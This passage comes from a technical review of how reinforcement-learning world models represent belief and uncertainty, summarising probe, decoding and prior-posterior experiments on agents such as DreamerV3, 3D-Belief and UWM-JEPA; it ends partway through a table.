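Guo and colleagues first tried this in a square gridworld room, where the agent moved and turned at random and saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it. At the start, the probe spread its probability over many positions. The agent saw nothing informative for the first 31 steps, but the spread still narrowed because the agent's actions ruled out some positions. At step 32 the top wall came into view, and the belief narrowed to three neighbouring states. After about 20 more steps of movement, the belief settled on one.

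A smaller example shows how actions can do this. Suppose an agent in a corridor of ten cells can see two cells in each direction. If it sees no wall, it must be in one of the six middle cells. It steps right and still sees no wall, so only five cells remain, an update of 0.26 bits. After five such steps only one cell is left. All six views are identical, so someone comparing camera frames would conclude that the agent had learned nothing. (Strictly, each empty view is evidence too, but it is only informative together with the movement.)

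In a 3D environment, the agent started in one of two parallel hallways that looked the same from inside. The probe's output showed the agent in both hallways. When the agent reached the exit and could see out, one of the two positions immediately disappeared. If both hallways were equally likely beforehand, that update was exactly one bit. All three training methods produced this behaviour, including frame prediction, which can only output an average frame. A latent state can therefore hold two distinct possibilities even when the agent's own decoder would average them.

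Results in four other 3D environments were more mixed. The table shows the probe's loss for position and orientation, where lower is better, averaged over two training runs.

| Environment | Frame prediction | CPC with actions, 1 step ahead | CPC with actions, up to 30 steps ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room, fixed objects | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Room, random objects | 0.52 | 2.27 | 0.69 |
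| Maze | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Hilly terrain | 1.83 | 3.35 | 1.59 |

The contrastive methods did much worse when they predicted only one step ahead than when they predicted up to 30 steps, probably because a classifier can often recognise the next frame from superficial details. Frame prediction did best in the simple rooms, but not in the terrain.

The room with random objects shows that uncertainty read from a probe can be misleading. The room is almost symmetric, and only faint pulses of light moving along the walls distinguish its two sides. The decoded belief often included both the agent's true position and its mirror image. An ideal observer of the same frames could have used the lights to tell them apart, so some of this apparent uncertainty was lost information.

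In a gridworld, one could settle such questions by running the exact Bayes filter on the agent's history and comparing its probabilities with the probe's. Comparing the probe with the agent's true position is a weaker test, because a probability of 0.5 for that position may be either a failure or the best possible answer given that history.

These experiments also don't separate the expectation from the correction as cleanly as an RSSM does. The vector $b_t$ already includes the current frame, so the change from $b_{t-1}$ to $b_t$ mixes predicted movement with new evidence. The network $g$ could provide the expectation separately, since it updates $b_{t-1}$ for the action before the next frame arrives, but a probe would have to be trained to decode its output.

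### Objects that stay in place while hidden

The same probes mostly failed to locate objects. In the maze and in the room with random objects, the loss for object positions was nearly the same for every training method, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the representations contained no information about those positions. The probe did well in the room with fixed objects, but it had probably just memorised where they always were.

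They suspected the objects weren't worth remembering, since an object that has left the view has little effect on later frames. To test this, they built two versions of a small room with two objects in random places. In one version, the objects did nothing. In the other, touching an object teleported the agent back to its starting point, which changes what it sees next.

| Training method | Loss for object position, inert objects | Loss, teleporting objects |
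| --- | --- | --- |
| Frame prediction | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| CPC, up to 30 steps | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| CPC with actions, up to 30 steps | 0.164 | 0.086 |

The decoded position of inert objects disappeared as soon as the agent turned away, while that of teleporting objects stayed on the map as the agent looked and walked elsewhere. When the agent had seen only one of the two objects, the probe still spread its estimate of the other's position over several places, but not over those the agent had already found empty.

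The comparison isn't fully controlled, because being teleported also tells the agent where an object is. But that can't explain why the inert objects disappeared from the decoded belief as soon as they left the view, even though the agent had seen them clearly. An object may therefore be missing from a decoded belief because keeping it didn't help the model meet the training objective.

Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, decoded whole maps rather than just positions. Their agent walked through a randomly generated city of coloured boxes, following a fixed policy that picked destinations and planned paths to them. The model received only first-person views and actions. A separate decoder, which did not influence the model's training, learned to turn the belief state into a view from above.

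In the decoded maps, a building appeared when the agent first saw it and stayed there after it had left the field of view. The simulator placed the buildings at random, so the decoder couldn't have predicted their positions from other cities and must have gotten them from the belief state.

Gregor and colleagues wanted to know what kind of training produces such a belief state. In theory, learning to predict the next frame is enough, because the probability of any longer future is a product of next-step probabilities:

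$$p(o_{t+1}, o_{t+2}, \dots \mid b_t) = p(o_{t+1} \mid b_t)\; p(o_{t+2} \mid b_{t+1}) \cdots$$

In practice, the last few frames nearly determine the next one. A model can predict it well without using anything from a minute ago, so the loss provides almost no gradient for remembering that far back. Training therefore used *overshooting*. A second network started from $b_t$ and received only the agent's next actions, and the model had to predict a frame several steps later. If the agent turns during those steps, that frame may show a building it last saw long before.

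They compared three losses: a contrastive loss, a loss for deterministic frame prediction, and the loss of a generative model that represents a distribution over frames. They also compared three memories: an ordinary recurrent network (an LSTM), one with added slots that store every past vector, and one with an added *Kanerva memory*, which compresses new information into what it already holds.

Longer overshoots improved decoding for all three losses, up to a point. The contrastive loss gave the most accurate positions at every overshoot length but poor maps. Gregor and colleagues suggest that knowing one's location is enough to tell moments within an episode apart, and that telling two random cities apart doesn't require a map of either. The generative loss gave the best maps and gained the most from overshooting, especially with the Kanerva memory. Its map error was about 117 with overshoots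 of up to 12 steps, compared with about 160 for the contrastive loss with one-step prediction, and the difference was easy to see in the detail of the maps.

The maps decoded from the slot memory were worse than those from the Kanerva memory, although the slot memory had stored everything. Gregor and colleagues think the information was probably there but hard for the decoder to extract. They see this as a reason why a belief state should do more than store complete information, since a recording of the agent's entire past would do that too.

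### Several versions of an unseen room

Some newer models produce several complete guesses about what the agent hasn't seen, in a form that people can look at directly.

In *3D-Belief*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a diffusion model that represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured 3D blobs called Gaussians. Each blob has a position, shape, colour and opacity, plus a vector that can be matched against words such as "bed". A fixed procedure renders the cloud from any viewpoint, so there is no learned image decoder that could add details of its own, although the diffusion model itself is designed to invent them.

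The model divides each scene into a part the agent has observed, $z^t_o$, and a part it has imagined. When a new frame arrives, it samples

$$z^{t+1} \sim p\big(z^{t+1} \mid o_{t+1},\, z^t_o\big)$$

The model adds what a new frame shows to the observed part of the scene, then discards the imagined part and generates it again, since the old guess may conflict with the new evidence. A Bayes filter would instead keep its old hypotheses and reweight them. If a picture from before the observation has a wardrobe in an unseen corner and a picture from after has a bookcase there, the new frame may have ruled out the wardrobe, or the model may have just drawn a different sample. Telling these apart requires sampling many scenes before and after the frame and comparing how often a wardrobe appears.

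Yin and colleagues measured how the guesses improve with evidence by showing the model 5%, 55% or 95% of an object and having it complete the rest. A vision-language model recognised the completed object in 17%, 93% and 91% of cases, respectively. The overlap with the true object, seen from above, rose from 0.15 to 0.48 and then 0.54. Most of the improvement in recognition had therefore occurred by the time about half the object was visible, while the shape continued to improve slightly.

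3D-Belief tested whether hidden objects persist by moving the imagined camera along 474 paths that led away from a view and back, then comparing the final view with the original. On a measure of perceptual difference where 0 means identical, 3D-Belief scored 0.12, while a baseline that generated a video and then reconstructed a 3D scene from it scored 0.56. In unseen parts of rooms, 3D-Belief was far better than the baseline at predicting which places were occupied or free (90% accuracy against 25%), but about equally good at predicting which objects were there (0.54 against 0.53 on a combined score of precision and recall).

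They then used the model to search for objects in simulated houses. At each step, the agent samples several scenes, renders what it would see along candidate paths, and picks the path that seems most likely to lead to the target. It found the target in 59% of episodes, compared with 45% for the best baseline, an agent based on the language model Gemini 3.0. Path efficiency was about the same (39% against 38%, with widely overlapping confidence intervals).

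In the most relevant ablation, restricting the agent to a single hypothesis lowered its success rate from 46% to 35%. The full model scored 59% in the other set of results, so the two sets shouldn't be mixed. The published percentages are consistent with roughly 120 episodes per model. If that is right, the 11-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, which makes it suggestive, but it could be chance.

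### Sampled maps and stubborn errors

A simpler task gives clearer evidence that several guesses are better than one. *Generative-Model Predictive Planning for Navigation in Partially Observable Environments* (Quilter, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefDiffusion, an agent that has to reach a goal in an unknown grid map. In the experiments, it knows only its position relative to the goal and the direction it is facing, so it discovers walls by bumping into them. A diffusion model uses the agent's history to sample maps of the surrounding area. The planner finds a path on each sampled map, then checks all the paths against a combined map in which a cell counts as blocked if it is blocked in enough of the samples.

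Planning on the individual maps preserves how locations depend on each other, which the combined map loses. Suppose a wall has one gap, equally likely to be on the left or the right. Every sampled map has exactly one gap. In the combined map, each position has a 50% chance of being open, so any threshold makes either both open or both closed.

Quilter and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes on 100 maps that the model had not seen in training. As a baseline, they trained the same type of network to predict a single map by minimizing squared error.

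| Maps used for planning | Goal reached |
| --- | --- |
| 1 predicted with squared error | 20.4% |
| 1 sampled | 33.0% |
| 5 sampled | 45.5% |
| 10 sampled | 47.3% |
| 15 sampled | 46.7% |

The squared-error maps lacked recognisable paths, and even a single sampled map was more useful. Most of the benefit of extra samples came from the first five, which suggests that a person inspecting this agent wouldn't need to look at hundreds.

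An agent trained by trial and error with an LSTM memory reached 45.5% after 500 million steps of experience, and BeliefDiffusion slightly exceeded that with a dataset of one million. But BeliefDiffusion's training data included the true maps, which the other agent never received, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of explicit beliefs. It's also unclear whether the sampled maps have the right frequencies. If 7 out of 10 show a gap on the left, these results don't establish that the gap is there 70% of the time.

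Some errors in the decoded maps survived direct evidence. In a test with random walks, the model marked 95.9% of the cells that the agent had bumped into as walls and 97.1% of the cells it had walked through as empty, so about 4% and 3% were still wrong. These error rates are the closest measured counterpart to a confident error that the agent corrects late, but they don't show how long each error lasted.

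A late correction isn't necessarily a fault. Go back to the ball behind one of two doors, and suppose the agent is 99.9% sure of the left door when the ball is on the right. Each glimpse provides independent evidence that favours the right door by 4.5 to 1. An exact Bayes filter then gives these probabilities for the left door:

| Glimpses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
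| Belief in "left" | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 70.9% | 35.1% |

In a decoded image, the first two glimpses would change almost nothing, and then the ball would seem to jump across between the third and the fifth, even though each glimpse shifts the odds by the same factor. To call an agent stubborn, one has to show that its belief switched later than the filter's would have, given the same prior. An agent may also be slow because its prior was unreasonably confident, which is a fault in its training rather than in its updating.

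### Carrying a belief through unobserved steps

Sampled maps and scenes are easy to inspect, but an agent can also store its belief as a mathematical object that represents uncertainty explicitly. In *UWM-JEPA*, Radha and Goktas (2026) built a JEPA whose latent state is a *density matrix* $\rho$, a tool from quantum mechanics. Theirs is a 16 × 16 matrix whose eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to 1, like probabilities. The state is certain if one eigenvalue is 1, and as uncertain as possible if all of them are 1/16.

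The model has separate operations for observing and predicting:

$$\rho \;\to\; \frac{K_o\, \rho\, K_o^\dagger}{\mathrm{Tr}\big(K_o\, \rho\, K_o^\dagger\big)} \quad \text{(observe } o\text{)} \qquad\qquad \rho \;\to\; U_a\, \rho\, U_a^\dagger \quad \text{(predict after action } a\text{)}$$

An observation reweights the state and then rescales it, as in the correction step of a Bayes filter. The prediction step uses a unitary matrix $U_a$, which leaves the state's eigenvalues unchanged, so prediction alone can't make the state as a whole more or less uncertain. In a Bayes filter, by contrast, uncertainty can grow during prediction if the world is random. However, the readouts use only part of the state matrix, and the uncertainty of that part can change.

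Radha and Goktas tested UWM-JEPA on a simulated oscillating system in which the velocity is hidden. Given the observations up to some moment and the next five actions, the model had to predict whether the velocity would be positive five steps later. It was right in 77% of cases. A JEPA with an ordinary LSTM and the same number of trainable parameters gave the same answer in all 500 test cases and was right in 53% of them. Giving UWM-JEPA the wrong actions lowered its accuracy to 64%. With no actions, its accuracy was still 73%, so most of its advantage came from information it already held when the prediction began.

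The task doesn't require a density matrix, though. An LSTM trained directly to predict the sign of the velocity was right 96% of the time. In another variant, a larger LSTM was trained as a JEPA. A readout was right 87% of the time when applied to its encoding of the true later situation, but only 48% of the time when applied to its prediction of that encoding. The ordinary JEPA's problem was therefore predicting without observations, not a lack of capacity to represent the answer.

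A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. Probes recovered the hidden velocity about equally well from both models' current states ($R^2$ of 0.90 and 0.89). After three steps without observations, probe scores were lower than for a state that included the observations, by 0.07 for UWM-JEPA and 0.68 for the LSTM. At five steps, the horizon on which both had trained, the gap was 0.09 for UWM-JEPA but only 0.01 for the LSTM. Intermediate states in a rollout can evidently be unreadable even when the model gets the endpoint right, so decoding every step as a video could make a sound prediction look wrong.

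Radha and Goktas say that, to their knowledge, their model is the first JEPA-type world model to treat the latent state as an explicit belief. But *VJEPA* (2026), which appeared a few months earlier, describes a JEPA that predicts a distribution over latent states and can support similar reasoning. Radha and Goktas also don't claim that their model's uncertainty is calibrated. Showing that it is would require comparing it with the true probabilities.

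### A belief that changes without new evidence

In all these experiments, the belief changes because the agent moves or sees something. Benfeghoul and colleagues instead had DreamerV3 revise its latent state while the input frame and the model's weights stayed fixed.

An exact Bayes filter would have no reason to do this, since the history fully determines its belief. Dreamer's encoder only approximates the exact posterior in a single pass, and the error is the gap between the two sides of the bound used in training. For one frame, with $\mathcal{B}$ as the bound,

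$$\ln p(o_t \mid h_t) - \mathcal{B} = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\big]$$

More computation on the same evidence can therefore bring the belief closer to what the model itself implies. Their procedure runs at every time step, before the agent acts:

1. Take the most probable $z_t$ from the encoder.
2. Let the policy act in imagination for $\lambda$ steps, several times.
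3. Measure how uncertain those imagined futures are, either by the information that each imagined frame would add or by the disagreement within a set of extra predictors.
4. Adjust the memory $h_t$ slightly in the direction that lowers this uncertainty.
5. Run the encoder again on the same frame with the new $h_t$, and repeat. A penalty applies if $z_t$ moves more than 1 nat from where it started.

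Unlike an ordinary observation, this procedure changes the memory $h_t$ right away.

With $\lambda = 1$ and the information measure, the reconstruction of the current frame improved right away. With $\lambda = 8$, in a large outdoor environment, the immediate change was almost impossible to detect, yet reconstructions over whole episodes improved more. Benfeghoul and colleagues' explanation is that the revised state led the agent to choose different actions, which took it to places the model could represent better. In this case, the change in the latent state became visible only through the agent's later actions.

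It is less certain that the revised belief is better. The procedure favours states from which the future looks predictable, and an agent can also make the future look predictable by ignoring real uncertainty. In the Atari game Alien, where nothing is hidden from view, longer imagined futures often made reconstructions worse.

The scores are also hard to interpret. In a navigation task that the researchers built themselves, the standard agent averaged 0.68 and the two revised versions 0.66 and 0.67. In the 4% of episodes where the standard agent scored below zero, it averaged −0.20 and the revised agents about 0.61. But the revised agents often did worse where the standard agent had done best, and two equally good agents whose mistakes fall in different episodes would produce the same pattern. Shifting $h_t$ by the same amount in a random direction would be a useful control. The evidence is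 better in one of the other 3D tasks, where the revised agents scored higher overall when the agent had trained for 2.5 million steps or less.

In such an agent, the image decoded from the first posterior no longer shows the state the agent acts on, so the recording needs another row, decoded after the revision.

### From small worlds to larger agents

These experiments depend on conditions that larger agents rarely meet. A probe needs a list of possible answers and a simulator that supplies the right one for each training frame. The list is complete for a room of a few hundred cells, but no one could list every situation a household robot might believe itself to be in. A probe for the position of a cup won't reveal the robot's belief that somebody is standing behind the door.

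The experimenters also chose much of what the agents did. Guo and colleagues' agents moved at random, and the agent in the city followed a fixed script. An agent that pursues a goal decides where to look, so it collects plenty of evidence about some things and almost none about others. Its errors may be concentrated in places a random walk would have covered.

Most of these worlds are also static. 3D-Belief assumes that only the camera moves, and the walls in BeliefDiffusion's maps stay fixed. In a static world, it is always correct for an object to persist in the decoded belief. When people or other agents can move things, the belief should gradually spread out again, and a decoded object that stays sharp for an hour in a busy kitchen is a sign of overconfidence.

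It is also not obvious how the results would change with larger models. Within a single paper, the best training method for decoding position differed between a plain room and a hilly landscape, and memory for objects depended on whether touching them had any effect. A larger model might use its spare capacity to store the objects that have no effect too, or it might store the scene in more abstract terms that these decoders can't render.

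Experimenters can still set up a scene whose contents they know outside a simulator, but it takes more work. Yin and colleagues also ran a version of their model on a real robot in a mock apartment, where it found its target in 56% of episodes, compared with 23% for the Gemini agent. In a room like that, experimenters could hide objects behind a screen, record the sampled scenes as the robot approached, and count how many contained the right object before that object came into view.

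## Measurements of how far expectations depart from what is then observed

A decoded image reveals a wrong expectation only if the decoder can render the error and the viewer notices it. Several research groups have instead numerically compared the latent state the agent predicted with the one it formed after the observation. Some use a probe to read the same fact from both states. Others measure the distance between the two vectors, or the KL divergence between prior and posterior.

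A difference counts against an agent only if the agent could have predicted better from its earlier evidence. In the earlier example of a ball behind one of two doors, even an ideal observer who looks for a shadow under the left door expects an update of 0.35 bits, because nobody can know beforehand whether the shadow will be there.

### Obstacles that fade from imagined states

In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) studied an RSSM that learned from 96,000 frames of expert driving and drives a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its planner scores candidate action sequences by rolling them out for 12 to 15 steps, so its choices depend on prior states. They asked whether those states still represent the obstacles that the posterior represents.

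While training the world model, they trained a small network to read from the posterior whether an obstacle was present. They then collected 100 driving sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, and applied the frozen network to the posterior at the moment the car met the obstacle. From that state, they used the model to predict the next 15 steps under the agent's planned actions and applied the network again along the way.

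| State | AUC | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| Prior, 1 imagined step | 0.788 | 3.59 |
| Prior, 5 imagined steps | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| Prior, 10 imagined steps | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| Prior, 15 imagined steps | 0.707 | 2.11 |

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen state with an obstacle than to one without. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The 200 sequences form 10,000 such pairs, and the probe ranks about 8,510 of them correctly from posterior states and 7,070 after 15 imagined steps. The separation, which is the difference between the probe's average log-odds outputs for states with and without an obstacle, falls by 57%.

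With 100 sequences in each group, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the overall decline is probably not due to chance in which sequences were collected. But Kwon and colleagues ran all the sequences through a single trained model, and they call their work a single-seed case study. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained their lunar-landing model twice with the same seed and settings on two different graphics cards, and only one of the resulting models lost its ability to plan late in training.

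They also point out that the probe was trained only on posterior states and might read imagined ones badly. But they argue that a fixed offset between the two kinds of state would lower the score only at the first step, whereas the score keeps falling. This rules out a fixed offset but not a growing one. In Shah and Shrestha's experiment on a chaotic equation, imagined states moved further from the true encodings as the rollout went on, and a probe's errors could grow with that distance. Nearly half of the loss in separation also occurs at the first step, where the probe is first applied to a kind of state it was never trained on. The paper's abstract says the decay isolates the transition model as the bottleneck, but the body is more careful and proposes retraining the probe on imagined states as the clean next test.

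Kwon and colleagues compare each imagined state with the posterior at the start of the rollout, rather than with the posterior at the later moment being imagined. If the planned actions took the car past the obstacle, the obstacle would be missing from a correct prediction too. Passing it can hardly explain the drop after one step, but might contribute to the drop after fifteen.

The agent's driving was consistent with the probe results. The car avoided all 28 obstacles when the simulator supplied their coordinates, and none of nine without this help. However, Kwon and colleagues removed six aids at once, including a steering reflex, so the test doesn't show that fading obstacles caused the collisions. The planner's preferences could also have caused them. The planner favoured latent states typical of expert driving on a clear road, but in the original version, states with an obstacle scored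 as more typical than clear ones. After Kwon and colleagues corrected this, posterior states with an obstacle scored as less typical than clear ones, but the car still hit every obstacle.

The planner also estimated its own uncertainty from the disagreement among five separate networks that each predicted the next latent state. As an obstacle detector, this disagreement had an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after fifteen, which is close to chance. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the five networks share a blind spot. But disagreement normally indicates unfamiliar situations, and there's no particular reason for it to be higher near an obstacle. Testing whether it indicates lost information would require checking whether it is highest in the sequences where the probe's score falls most.

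### Facts that the agent's actions determine

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyShape, a test environment that shows a geometric shape in front of randomly chosen video backgrounds. The agent's actions determine the shape's form, size and colour, so a good model can predict all three any number of steps ahead, and a correct prediction must include them. The shape's position changes at random at every step, so no model can predict it.

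Zhang and colleagues trained probes for these attributes on the latent state right after encoding and again after 15 steps of imagination, for three training seeds. In DreamerV3, the form of the shape was readable at first but mostly lost after 15 steps. R2-Dreamer, which doesn't reconstruct images, had already lost information at encoding. Because they describe training probes at both stages, the loss during imagination is less likely than in the driving study to be explained by a probe that wasn't trained on imagined states.

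The position probe suggests why DreamerV3 forgets. Right after encoding, DreamerV3 stored the position almost perfectly because the position helps it redraw the frame, even though it doesn't help predict anything. Zhang and colleagues argue that a latent state full of such unpredictable detail encodes well but loses the relevant facts in a long rollout, because the dynamics predictor can't predict the noise mixed in with them.

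STARWM processes selected parts of the image separately from the background. An attention module selects these parts, and it is trained on how well the agent's action can be inferred from them and how closely the selections in consecutive frames match. Only the selected parts enter the RSSM. A second pathway supplies the background to the decoder during training but is dropped during imagination. Colour, form and size could still be decoded almost perfectly after 15 steps, while most of the information about position was missing from the start. In a variant where the shape moved along a predictable path, STARWM also retained its position.

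STARWM inherits its RSSM from DreamerV3 and changes only the encoder and decoder, so much of the loss that appears during prediction in DreamerV3 seems to come from what the encoder learned to store. STARWM's RSSM doesn't predict the background, so a missing background in a decoded rollout doesn't measure how good the prediction is.

### Latent rollout consistency

A probe can only test facts that somebody thought to label. Latent rollout consistency (LRC), the score that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used in their CartPole simulations, needs no labels because it compares entire latent states. If $\hat z_{e,H}$ is the state predicted $H$ steps ahead from the recorded actions of test episode $e$, and $z_{e,H}$ is the encoding of what actually happened, the score is

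$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \|z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H}\|^2}{\sum_e \|z_{e,H} - \bar z_H\|^2}$$

where $\bar z_H$ is the average encoding over all episodes. Strictly, they compute an $R^2$ for each entry of the latent state and weight it by how much that entry varies, but this comes to the same formula. A score of 30% means that the squared error is still 70% as large as that of always predicting the average. The score can also be negative.

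DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM were tested on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart (CartPole), and moving a two-joint arm to a target (Reacher). Four seeds of each model were trained for each task, once with images as input and once with the true physical state. The test data for each task was 1,000 episodes of semi-random movement. For DreamerV3, 500 sampled rollouts were averaged, which gives it an advantage because squared error favours averages.

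All three models predicted worse from images than from physical states, and the gap widened as the rollout continued. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used probes to decode pole angles from some CartPole rollouts. The predictions from images departed from the true movement within 30 steps, which they give as 0.6 seconds of simulated time in one passage and 0.3 seconds in a later one.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still earned high rewards. One version of TD-MPC2 earned 865 in CartPole, close to the 878 it earned with physical states, although its LRC after 30 steps was 5%. The corresponding version of LeWM had an LRC of 94% but earned 195. This is partly because the agents choose actions differently. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn a policy together with the world model, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that this policy may use shortcuts or contain predictive information of its own. LeWM learns no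 policy and has to plan with its predictions, which were good over 30 steps, but swinging up a pole takes longer than that.

LeWM's planner worked better when a frozen probe decoded each predicted latent state into physical quantities and the planner used those quantities to measure the distance to the goal. In most of the agents covered so far, only human viewers use the decoder's output, but here a decoding error could change the agent's actions.

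LRC scores are hard to compare between models because each model is tested in its own latent space. A model that never stores a hard-to-predict quantity avoids the errors it would make in predicting it. DreamerV3 is also at a disadvantage if its latent state includes visual details that don't matter for control.

### Velocities and scrambled observations

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider next looked for the cause of the poor predictions. They trained probes to read each physical quantity from the encoded states, and compared their errors with those of a control that couldn't learn anything useful because its answers were shuffled. The errors for positions and angles were mostly between 0 and 7% of the control's. For velocities, they were between 3 and 22%, and models that took images as input did much worse than models that took physical states.

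This weakness is natural, because a single camera frame shows where a pole is but not how fast it is moving. It is also not visible in decoded images. Suppose the latent state contains the correct angle but is wrong about the speed by 20 degrees per second. The image decoded after the observation is perfect, but 0.6 seconds later the predicted angle is off by 12 degrees, even if the dynamics predictor makes no further mistake. This calculation ignores gravity, which would usually make the error larger.

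To test this explanation, they retrained the image-based CartPole models and gave the encoder the true velocities along with each frame. The models received no new velocities during a rollout. For TD-MPC2 and LeWM, they also gave the encoder one frame at a time instead of three.

| Model and input | LRC after 10 steps, images only | With velocities | Velocity error, images only | With velocities |
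| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | 63.8% | 37.9% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2, three frames | 29.6% | 80.8% | 11.5% | 1.9% |
| TD-MPC2, one frame | 27.7% | 79.5% | 130.6% | 1.8% |
| LeWM, three frames | 96.7% | 99.6% | 10.2% | 1.3% |
| LeWM, one frame | 79.4% | 99.3% | 130.4% | 1.3% |

The velocities helped TD-MPC2 and LeWM a great deal. But TD-MPC2's low score of 5% after 30 steps comes from the version with one frame and velocities. Its encoder captured the speeds almost exactly, so missing velocities can't explain why its later predictions failed.

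LeWM with one frame and no velocities still had an LRC of 79%, although the probe's velocity estimates were worse than the control's. A model can therefore have a fairly high LRC even when its latent state contains no usable information about velocity, which is why Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider combine LRC with probes.

They say the velocities had no effect on DreamerV3, but its score after ten steps fell from 63.8% to 37.9%. The velocity error hardly changed, so the model apparently made little use of the extra input. They suggest the cause may be that the RSSM's posterior receives the velocities but its prior does not.

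In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the models CartPole's five state variables instead of camera images, after passing the variables through a fixed, invertible scrambling function with up to three layers. The scrambled input still contained all the information, including velocities. LeWM solved the task with no scrambling and with one layer, but failed with two or three. One layer only mixes the variables linearly, and the second introduces the first nonlinearity, so LeWM failed as soon as the scrambling was nonlinear.

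Success and failure were associated with small differences in accuracy. With one layer of scrambling, the error in decoded positions was about 0.5% of the control's, and with two layers it was above 1.5%. An error of 1.5% would be invisible in most decoded images. But LRC fell at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show that the position error alone caused the difference in outcome.

### Crashes that imagination understates

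Like the obstacle probe in the driving study, the networks that predict reward in a Dreamer-style agent learn from posterior states but are applied to prior states during planning. In the lunar-landing model of Smolyanskiy and Shock, a crash gives a reward of −100. The reward network predicted about −80 from a posterior state that included the crash, but only −7 to −10 when the same crash had to be predicted 25 steps ahead. This happened in all eight training runs they checked, including those in which the agent planned well.

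The model may predict small numbers even when it expects a crash, because the penalty falls on a single time step. If it considers ten steps equally likely for the crash, its best prediction for each under squared error is −10. A network that misreads prior states would also produce small numbers, as would a predictor that misses crashes. In each case, the planner gets little warning and is guided mostly by the small rewards for slowing down and staying upright.

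Smolyanskiy and Shock also measured how well new observations correct an error in the latent state. They shifted the state in a direction that would change the next 25 predicted observations, then gave the model ten real ones. Between 64% and 93% of the error remained. Errors in directions that would not affect those predictions shrank to between 11% and 17% of their original size. A Kalman filter, which is the exact Bayes filter for linear systems with Gaussian noise, would do the opposite and correct the errors that observations reveal. Smolyanskiy and Shock attribute the result to the RSSM's design, in which the posterior corrects only $z_t$, while errors in $h_t$ depend on how the recurrent network carries them forward. The lander observes its full physical state at every step, so missing information can't be the reason.

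They had hoped to turn this kind of analysis into a warning sign. Their *reward observability fraction* (ROF) asks how much of what the reward network reads could be corrected by observations:

$$\mathrm{ROF} = \frac{\|P\,r\|^2}{\|r\|^2}$$

Here $r$ is the direction in latent space to which the predicted reward is most sensitive, and $P$ projects $r$ onto the directions that affect the next 25 observations. In a linear approximation of the model, those observations carry information about every direction $P$ keeps and none about the directions it removes.

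In one training run, ROF was strongly correlated with planning performance (−0.71), and they reported that it could predict when planning would collapse. In other runs the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79, and they withdrew the claim. ROF also depends on the scale of the latent state's entries. It was between 0.20 and 0.37 in the original coordinates and between 0.85 and 0.93 in standardised ones, although the model computes the same thing either way. Any measurement of length or distance in a latent space can have this problem, including a comparison of how far two models' predictions are from their encodings.

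### Surprise as a test for faulty sensors

An agent can also compute the gap between prior and posterior while it acts. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use this gap to detect faulty sensors. They added noise, glare, delays and other faults to the sensors of DreamerV3 agents in CARLA and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with hazards. The KL divergence between prior and posterior grew with the strength of the faults.

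For an agent with several sensors, their method looks for the combination that surprises the world model least:

$$\arg\min_{x \subseteq x_t} \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, x)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the set of all current sensor readings. The agent then acts on the posterior formed from that combination. A missing sensor would itself cause surprise, so Zollicoffer and colleagues randomly switched sensors off during training. In the CARLA tests, the agent continued to earn high rewards while up to five sensors failed, provided that at least one still worked.

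But a correct reading can be surprising too. Suppose the prior gives a 1% chance that a pedestrian is on the road, and one camera clearly shows a pedestrian. Accepting that image requires an update of about 4.6 nats. A second camera has frozen on a picture of the empty road, and accepting its image requires an update of only 0.01 nats. The method would therefore rely on the frozen camera. Zollicoffer and colleagues let the designer mark some sensors as required, which would reduce this risk, but they tested the method on corrupted sensors, not rare events.

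An agent with only one sensor can't compare combinations of sensors, so Zollicoffer and colleagues use a different signal. The model reconstructs each frame without using its memory, and if the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, it tries to clean up the image. If that fails, the agent ignores the frame and continues from its own prediction. Because the check doesn't use memory, an ordinary-looking pedestrian in an unexpected place would pass it. An agent that ignores a frame also has to drive on prior states, and obstacles faded in those states in the driving study by Kwon and colleagues. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that such an agent could act cautiously, for example by pulling over.

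### Doubt based on past experience

The KL divergence requires an observation, so it can't warn an agent about a future that it is only imagining. It can also fail when the prior and the posterior are wrong in the same way. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, present LucidWM, which estimates how much experience supports each prediction. The dynamics predictor of a model like DreamerV3 outputs a score for each possible value of the latent variable. LucidWM converts these scores into amounts of evidence, adds them up to a total $S$, and defines the doubt as

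$$u = \frac{W}{W + S}$$

where $W$ is a constant, for example 2. If the evidence totals 8, the doubt is 0.2, and with no evidence it is 1. An additional loss pushes the evidence toward zero except where observed transitions support it. Two predictions can then be equally sharp while having very different amounts of doubt.

LucidWM multiplies together the trust in each step of a rollout, where trust is essentially one minus the doubt. At a constant doubt of 0.05, the trust after 15 steps is about 0.54, so rewards that far ahead count for about half their value when the agent compares plans.

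Wen and colleagues trained agents in a maze, then opened a door to a sealed room and checked which signals separated views of the new room from familiar views. The table shows the AUC for four world models.

| World model | Doubt in LucidWM | KL between posterior and prior | One-step prediction error |
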